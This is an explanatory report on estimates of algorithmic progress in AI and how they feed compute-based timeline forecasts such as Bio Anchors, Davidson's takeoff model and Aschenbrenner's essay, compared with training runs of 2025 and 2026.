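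The gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain was about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the older estimates, even though the calculation allows for differences between developers. But the calculation assumes that a developer's advantage stays constant over time, so it only partly addresses Whitfill's objection. On a mathematics benchmark, the shared gain was 11-fold.

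Mertens and colleagues also show how much the fixed-score method depends on which models a researcher includes. The least compute that any major developer used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold within the study period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, because the best model of the last period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first period.

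Single benchmarks are hard to use over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. According to Epoch AI, their main method gave a 6-fold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability, with an interval of 2 to 50. Another way of fitting the same data gave 20-fold. Tracking the least computing used to reach a given ability gave about 10-fold, with individual results from 2 to 400.

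### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern model and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. The newer activation function, a simple calculation between layers, saved about 15% of the compute. A better way to encode the position of words saved about 31%, and a better training algorithm saved almost half. Together, these gains came to less than tenfold.

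The gains also overlapped. Individual measurements implied that four improvements to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models, would together multiply efficiency 3.4-fold, but a model with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A forecaster who combines published savings from individual papers will therefore overestimate the total.

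Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads a passage one token at a time, with the Transformer. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves for the two designs to 10²³ FLOP and including the other improvements gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold.

The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. In a later revision of the paper, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

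C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

and the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.4 times as large.

The other gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla study's advice to train smaller models on more text, which was worth nearly tenfold at the scale of 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and this change account for 91% of the total. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain doesn't depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to 9% a year.

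These extrapolations are very long. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute the researchers extended the curves to, and none of the Transformers had more than 29 million parameters. The revision changes the gain at the smallest scale from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold and the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller puts that total anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay as measured. The yearly rate over those 11 years varies less, from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

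Gundlach and colleagues also had little earlier work to draw on for how best to scale LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments didn't cover better data or any training after pretraining. Ho at Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that gains of this kind can't easily explain why models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

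If gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the starting point. Suppose developers invent nothing and train the same kind of sparse Transformer every year, with 4.2 times more compute than the year before. Their methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with each larger run, but they stay twice as efficient as dense Transformers and so show no improvement over them. A forecaster who starts from today's models should use the comparison with dense Transformers.

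### Better data or better models?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic progress were 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both models are Transformers and their designs aren't very different. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a great deal for it, and Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

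An experiment published in September 2026 compared the two kinds of gain directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of the seven recipes and seven collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

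Changing the data and models together cut the compute needed by about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Changing only the data cut it by 1.51-fold a year, and changing only the models cut it by 1.24-fold a year. Multiplying the total gains from each change would have given a 44-fold cut, about three times too much.

These runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest current ones, so the experiment may overstate the share of the gain due to data. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while in the filtering experiments described earlier, larger runs could use a larger share of the web. Many changes to model design matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long passages, benefits that a small run can't show. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, which contains a lot of code, scientific papers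 and legal text, did worse than the 2019 collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the questions were mostly about ordinary English prose. The researchers also left out synthetic text and everything after pretraining, so the total gain in practice is probably larger than 15-fold.

A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), reached a similar estimate for models by a rougher method. It argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It tests this on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post's author, who admits to having no experience training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware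 accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and more efficient software for 2.5. Excluding hardware, these factors multiply to a 100-fold gain over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and that Muon, a newer training algorithm, had alone saved about half the compute. One of the researchers replied that Muon and several of the other innovations came after the period they had studied. The commenter added that Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with a tenth of the compute, though its developers had used no synthetic data. The post's author again suspected that training data explained the result, because Gopher's included about 20 times as much text from books.

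They also disagreed about what to count as data. Another commenter argued that better synthetic text is an algorithmic improvement, because producing it takes a better algorithm. Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify, because its practice problems were of little use until developers had a method for training models on them.

The split also depends on how researchers measure ability. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used loss on fixed collections of text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, better training data improves this loss only slightly. Training data chosen to resemble a benchmark's questions, however, raises scores on that benchmark. Millidge's argument therefore explains rapid progress on benchmarks better than it explains the 2024 estimate. The Transformer's growing advantage is the more likely explanation for that estimate.

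### What the rates imply for forecasts

The table gives the main estimates and what each would add up to if it held for five years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 experiment | Small models, data and recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 10 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Extrapolated from small models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 40 |
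| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed text, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold | 240 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gain shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5-fold | 525 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 7,800 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 1 million |

Ho's own guess, in his 2026 review for Epoch AI, is that the computing needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, or 100,000-fold over five years. His 80% interval is 2- to 50-fold a year, and he says the numbers might change from day to day. His guess is higher than most estimates in the table partly because it includes training after pretraining. He and a colleague had estimated that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10-fold on some benchmarks, but a forecaster can't assume a discovery of that size every year.

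If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 3,000-fold in five years. Algorithmic progress of 1.57-fold a year would multiply that by only about 10, so nearly all the growth in effective compute would come from chips. Progress of 10-fold a year would multiply it by 100,000, which is more than the chips contribute. The two results differ by a factor of about 10,000, much more than the hundredfold range Epoch AI gave for the compute that electrical power would allow in 2030.

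Forecasters usually multiply the two kinds of growth. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does this with compute needs that halve about once a year, and Bio Anchors, a well-known forecast of advanced AI, used a slower rate. If gains depend on scale, however, the two aren't independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this by replacing the usual formula

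capability = A × T

with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, the first formula gives a capability of 100,000. The second gives 10,000, because the training run is too small to benefit fully from the methods. Under the second formula, improving the methods further would not increase capability, while 10 times as much compute would make it 100 times as large.

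Real progress lies somewhere between the two formulas, and the choice between them matters most for forecasts in which compute grows slowly. If a power shortage kept training runs at their present size for five years, a forecaster who treats 2.2-fold yearly progress as independent of compute would still expect a 55-fold gain. If only the 9% a year that doesn't depend on scale continued, the gain would be 1.5-fold. That is probably too low, since it leaves out better data, but a forecaster who assumes a lower limit on compute should usually expect a smaller gain from methods too.

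Hardware gains can also be counted twice. If a new chip handles less precise numbers and engineers adapt the training software to use them, a developer may attribute the saving to a better method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this inflates Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year. Epoch AI's power forecast already includes a doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, so multiplying it by a rate that includes the same change would count that doubling again.

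Gains from data may also shrink. The collections in the September 2026 experiment are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, and developers can select the best pages from a fixed archive only so many times. If gains from data stopped today and those from better recipes continued at 1.24-fold a year, the total gain over five years would be threefold instead of tenfold. Text from human experts, synthetic data and practice problems for reinforcement learning don't come from that archive, so their gains could last longer.

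The rates also affect when text runs out. In the earlier example of 300 trillion tokens and demand growing 2.4-fold a year, the supply lasts 3.4 years if methods don't improve. If developers used every gain to train on less text, their text needs would fall with the square root of their compute needs. The supply would then last 4.6 years with 1.57-fold annual progress and 9.2 years with threefold progress, and it would never run out with tenfold progress. These figures overstate the delay to the extent that the measured gains come from better filtering, because the 300 trillion estimate already includes the effect of filtering.

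## Why did forecasts that multiply computing by efficiency differ by decades?

Some forecasters multiply growth in computing by growth in efficiency to predict when AI will reach a given ability. The best-known forecast of this kind, from 2020, gave a median date of about 2052. Others have since put different numbers into the same or a similar calculation and got dates from about 2030 to about 2090.

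### How Bio Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone would be able to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She wrote the report, usually called Bio Anchors, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to it, the framework treats compute as the key bottleneck. Cotra compared the compute a transformative model would need with the effective compute a developer could afford:

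effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better methods

If the requirement is R times what developers can afford today, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, they will reach it after

t = log(R) / log(g)

years. The formula for when text runs out has the same form. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the same three kinds of growth with a different estimate of the requirement.

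Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Her main method uses the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of work at human speed. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of examples a model of this size needs to learn from. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the model works before it gets useful feedback. Predicting the next word takes about a second, but a model learning to run research projects might need years of work per example. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, since the compute requirement could range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on its length.

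She added three rougher estimates, based on the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, the size of the human genome, and all the computation animal brains performed during evolution. For each estimate, or anchor, she also assumed a rate at which better methods would reduce the requirement and a limit on the total reduction.

| Anchor | Weight | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest possible gain |
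|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The middle of the range is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more than developers used to train GPT-3 in 2020. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the estimated chance that transformative AI would exist was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

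### An efficiency rate from image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. They also describe a set of mathematical optimisation problems on which the speed of commercial software, run on fixed hardware, doubled every 13 months for 21 years. A colleague told Cotra that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

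Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She argued that researchers can work directly on a clear benchmark such as image classification, but they can't directly reduce the computing needed to train a transformative model that nobody has built. The reductions would have to come from techniques developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computing needed to train it fell by half. Cotra acknowledged that this adjustment was largely a matter of judgement and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

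Hernandez and Brown had given reasons to assume large efficiency gains. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation model had fallen 61-fold in three years, or almost fourfold a year. It had fallen eightfold in a year for the Go program AlphaGo Zero and fivefold in two months for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, although each of those two gains came from a single research group. They also thought their method missed the largest reductions. It measures gains only after a model first reaches an ability, so it leaves out the earlier advances that made the ability feasible, which they thought might amount to a gain of 100-fold or more.

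However, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the images. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy by then, but training continued for 90 passes.

In hindsight, translation was the better guide to efficiency gains in language models. But its 61-fold gain came from comparing an early neural translation system with the Transformer, and forecasters could not count on a comparable invention every three years. Cotra's caution was reasonable given so few measurements, though her model's results depended on the assumed rate of efficiency gains much more than the evidence for that rate justified.

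### What the inputs turned out to be

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Its main prediction, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Alexander used this comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to explain why Cotra's date had come to look twenty years too late.

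| Factor | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 23% |
| Gain from better methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed gain from methods, and the shares are on a logarithmic scale. Alexander considers Cotra and Davidson close on the growth of spending and of compute per dollar. But they left out the growing length of training runs, which could explain most of the gap in compute. If runs lengthened 20% a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 power forecast, training compute would have grown 3.3-fold a year under Cotra and Davidson's other assumptions.

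Growth in Cotra's forecast slows after 2025, so a single yearly rate doesn't describe it. She expected the largest training budget to rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. With compute per dollar doubling every 2.5 years and methods improving 1.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year afterwards. Crox gives a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original model, compared with 12-fold in Epoch AI's data.

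Cotra's forecast of training compute for 2025 was accurate, but she overestimated the cost of compute. At her assumed price, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times her original figure. At that price, the same run would cost about $105 million.

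Alexander blames the error in estimated algorithmic progress on the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and that researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while many remained for the hardest tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers supports this, since compute needs fell much faster at high accuracy than at low accuracy. But Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a considerably more accurate classifier, halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. Cotra therefore had some evidence that the choice of target didn't matter much.

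### Twelve orders of magnitude

Small differences in yearly growth add up over twelve orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. The table shows how long that growth would take at a constant rate.

| Training compute | Better methods | Effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold, as assumed | 1.3-fold, as assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold, Hernandez and Brown unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18 |
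| 3.6-fold, as measured | 1.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 18 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold, as measured | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.57-fold, September 2026 experiment | 5.6-fold | 16 |
| 3.6-fold | 10-fold, Anson Ho's guess | 36-fold | 8 |

Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years between the first row and the fifth. Most of the remaining error comes from using image classifiers as the guide. If the slow rate from the September 2026 experiment is closer to the truth, her 1.3-fold figure was much less wrong than Alexander suggests.

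Alexander argues that correcting the assumed rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The table supports this, but Cotra's model also limits the total gain. For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, the limit is 1,000-fold. At threefold a year, developers would reach it by late 2026, after which the faster rate would have no further effect.

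The next table shows how much this matters. The calculation starts from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and assumes a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. Spending and compute per dollar grow as Cotra assumed, with spending limited to 1% of American GDP. Gains from better methods accumulate from 2020 and stop suddenly at their limit, whereas her curves level off gradually.

| Yearly gain from methods | Date with no limit | Date with a 1,000-fold limit |
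|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2047 | 2048 |
| 1.7-fold | 2039 | 2048 |
| 3-fold | 2033 | 2048 |
| 10-fold | 2028 | 2048 |

With the limit in place, the rate of progress does not affect this simplified date, because even the slowest rate reaches the 1,000-fold limit before 2048. A forecaster who corrected only the rate would have predicted a date about fifteen years later than one who also removed the limit. Changing the rate would still affect the chance of an early date, particularly under anchors with lower requirements.

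### One model, three dates

People also disagreed about inputs other than the rate at which methods improve. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, re-ran Cotra's model with his own best guesses. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, re-ran it with predictions from about 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) who had taken part in a 2022 tournament.

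| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training budget doubles every | 2 years | no change listed | 8.4 years |
| Better methods halve compute needs every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | about 2090 |

Hobbhahn and the superforecasters expected methods to improve at nearly the same rate, yet their dates are more than fifty years apart. Hadshar attributes most of the difference between the superforecasters' date and Cotra's to prices and, above all, spending. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low when Hadshar wrote in 2023.

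Their rate for better methods applied only to image classifiers, so Hadshar also tried a slower rate for a transformative model, as Cotra had done. This barely changed the result, because when spending grows slowly and the total gain is limited, the timing of that gain matters little.

Hobbhahn's earlier date also depends on a lower estimate of the training compute required. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations per second as the brain, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third as many as the brain. Cotra derived the number of parameters from the number of operations, so Hobbhahn's assumption makes both about 30 times smaller, and a model with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples. With α at about 0.8, Cotra's central estimate, the compute requirement falls roughly 500-fold, a difference that 3.6-fold annual growth would take almost five years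 to cover. Hobbhahn also gave less weight to the evolution anchor, which has the highest compute requirement of the six.

### Re-running Davidson's model

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox changed two things, and faster growth accounts for only part of the shift.

Davidson's model expresses efficiency gains as a return on research. Each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so his original 18% annual growth in inputs makes methods about 1.23 times as efficient each year. Crox raised growth in inputs to 2.4-fold a year, which gives

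2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

and matches Epoch AI's estimate. Together with faster growth in training compute, this moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then extrapolated using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. On its own, this change moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028, and the average over faster and slower scenarios was about 2030.

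Lowering the requirement therefore moved the date by eight years, while correcting the growth rates moved it by about five. The growth rates came from published data, but Crox described the 2.5% as hard to ground in evidence. In his calculation, the measured rates produce a date near 2030 only with a much lower requirement.

### A forecast with a faster rate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same multiplication in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Effective compute would then grow tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold that Alexander takes from Epoch AI. With Cotra's rate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, the same growth in training compute would increase effective compute only 4.1-fold a year.

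Growth of tenfold a year would amount to a 10,000-fold increase in the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023. Aschenbrenner thought this made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He counted some other gains separately, such as those from letting models use tools or reason at length, so his efficiency rate covers fewer kinds of gains than Ho's guess of tenfold a year.

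Aschenbrenner treated the shortage of text as a source of uncertainty and left it out when he multiplied computing by efficiency. He noted that removing duplicates from Common Crawl left only about 30 trillion tokens, twice what Meta had used for Llama 3. He expected developers to get around the limit with synthetic data, models that learn by competing against themselves, and reinforcement learning.

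On his own figures, developers could get to 2027 without any of these. If training compute grows 3.2-fold a year, runs will be 100 times as large in four years. By the square rule, they will then need ten times as much text, or 130 trillion tokens, compared with the 13 trillion estimated for GPT-4. Under the 2023 formula for repeated text, about five passes over 30 trillion tokens would be enough. Fivefold overtraining would raise the need to about 290 trillion tokens, or 14 passes, and the shortage would begin to matter at that point.

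A scorecard published two years later rated the essay's forecast of effective compute as on track. It relied on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, who found that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. The scorecard also found that investment had grown faster than Aschenbrenner predicted.

This is better evidence about compute than about efficiency, because over one year his rate for better methods differs from Cotra's by only 0.4 orders of magnitude, less than the scatter among models. Separate estimates support his rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives threefold.

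The scorecard marked only one prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner expected secret techniques to keep the leading American developers well ahead of open models, but by mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind, partly because DeepSeek had developed and published its own efficient designs.

### Was the requirement known any better?

Alexander mostly blames one growth rate, but critics had doubted the compute requirement from the start. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and argues that the report should therefore do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty.

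Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. The most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average, and using it alone barely changes the date. He adds that differences between horizons matter little across twelve orders of magnitude. Yet the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6-fold annual growth, covering that gap takes almost 13 years, which is more than the ten-year difference between using the assumed and measured growth rates. Even at 10.7-fold, it takes almost seven. Cancellation also shows only that the average is stable, since anchors unrelated to the true requirement could cancel just as well.

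David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra converted the brain's computation into a requirement for AI by estimating how much worse human designs are than natural ones, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little information about the AI methods of 2020 in particular.

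The forecast multiplies the requirement by progress since 2020, so if the comparisons fit 2000 or 2040 as well as 2020, the starting point is uncertain by 20 years of progress. That is a factor of about 190 at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, but about 3.5 billion at threefold a year. A faster rate therefore also makes the requirement more uncertain. In Cotra's defence, she also compared existing AI models with animals of similar computing power, such as bees, and those comparisons do depend on the date.

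The requirement also included an assumption about data efficiency. Based on scaling studies from before Chinchilla, Cotra expected a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to need about 10 trillion examples. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6,000 trillion, or 600 times as many. If each example is a token, the larger figure raises the requirement by 2.8 orders of magnitude and delays the date by five years at 3.6-fold annual growth. It is also about 15 times the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Cotra had assumed that the cost of collecting data would be negligible.

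We can't tell from the speed of AI progress since 2020 whether the growth rate or the requirement was the larger error, because a model may arrive early if effective compute grew faster than expected or if the task needed less of it. If methods improved only 1.57-fold a year, today's models reached their abilities with much less effective compute than Alexander's account implies, and Cotra's main error was probably setting the requirement too high.

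### Single values and adjustable inputs

Cotra gave the requirement a probability distribution but used single values for the growth rates. Hobbhahn objected that this made the model overconfident and thought the rates should be distributions that change over time. Alexander agrees that a formal analysis might then have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Readers could change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, but her published probabilities didn't account for the possibility that she had the rates wrong. Allowing methods to improve between 1.3- and 3-fold a year would have given a range of 13 to 22 years to gain twelve orders of magnitude.

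The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist nearly identified the problem before there was data to show it. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on Moore's law, the historical growth in the number of components on a chip, and added, almost in passing, that its forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers.

Other critics think Alexander judges the method too favorably. Multiplying rough guesses works when each one is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be off by a factor of about five. But if one input is off by ten orders of magnitude, the product will be badly wrong even if the others are accurate. These critics suspect that the biological requirement was such an input.

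They also doubt that a better efficiency rate would have led to an earlier published date. Someone who found 2030 implausible in 2020 could have entered a faster rate and then raised the computing requirement to offset it. Alexander considers this unlikely because Cotra used the only relevant study she knew of. But when she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five parts of the argument, and none of the changes was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls getting a median of about 2030 by entering his own values in her spreadsheet. Since careful users can get dates as far apart as 2030 and 2052 from the same model, its results reflect their assumptions more than they test them.

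The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he expected new kinds of methods that no smooth efficiency rate could represent. Alexander thinks this has not happened. The closest candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but he considers their effect too small to explain an error of this size. Critics reply that these models allowed rapid progress without the usual growth in training compute, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

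Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions Cotra hadn't made. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. But those limits also depend on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. The short-horizon anchor, near the low end of the range, is eight orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Effective compute reaches it in 2034 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and in 2028 if it grows 10.7-fold.

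## How have the ceilings compared with the models and data centres of 2025 and 2026?

It is too early to judge forecasts for 2028 or 2030, but by late 2026 we can check their inputs. Developers have trained on several times as much text as was available according to the 2022 forecast. One of the largest known training runs was close to the size that Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast implied for when the run took place. The supply of chips and power has grown at least as fast as that forecast assumed.

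### How to score a ceiling

Most of these forecasts are conditional. Lohn and Musser, for example, extended a trend that they expected to break before a training run could cost more than American GDP. Ceilings are harder to test than dates because a developer may stay below one for lack of money or interest. Only a training run that exceeded a ceiling could refute it outright, but anyone can check whether chips and power are growing as fast as the forecasters assumed.

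If text still hasn't run out in 2030, the stock may have been larger than Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Alternatively, developers may have put their compute into reasoning training instead of larger datasets, or found methods that get the same results from less text. Only the first explanation would mean that the researchers had underestimated the supply. Errors in the estimated stock and growth rate can also cancel out. With twice the stock, and datasets growing 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, text would still run out in early 2028.

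Developers of the largest models now disclose very little. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have reported its computing capacity over several years, in gigawatts. Most figures for training compute are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI labels its own estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a threefold error equals nine months of growth and a 30-fold error almost two and a half years.

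### The largest training runs

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, about 50 times as much as for GPT-4. The table compares this run with earlier ones. The last column divides each run's compute by the amount expected at its date if compute grew 4.1-fold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, the growth path Epoch AI used to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030.

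| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Relative to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimated | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed parameters and tokens | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Estimated | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | Estimated | 1.3 |

Grok 3 was about a year ahead of the path, but GPT-6 Astra was only about two months ahead. The largest run in the table grew 2.5-fold in the 19 months between them, or 1.8-fold a year. That rate depends on two estimates, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that public reports may overstate Grok 3's compute.

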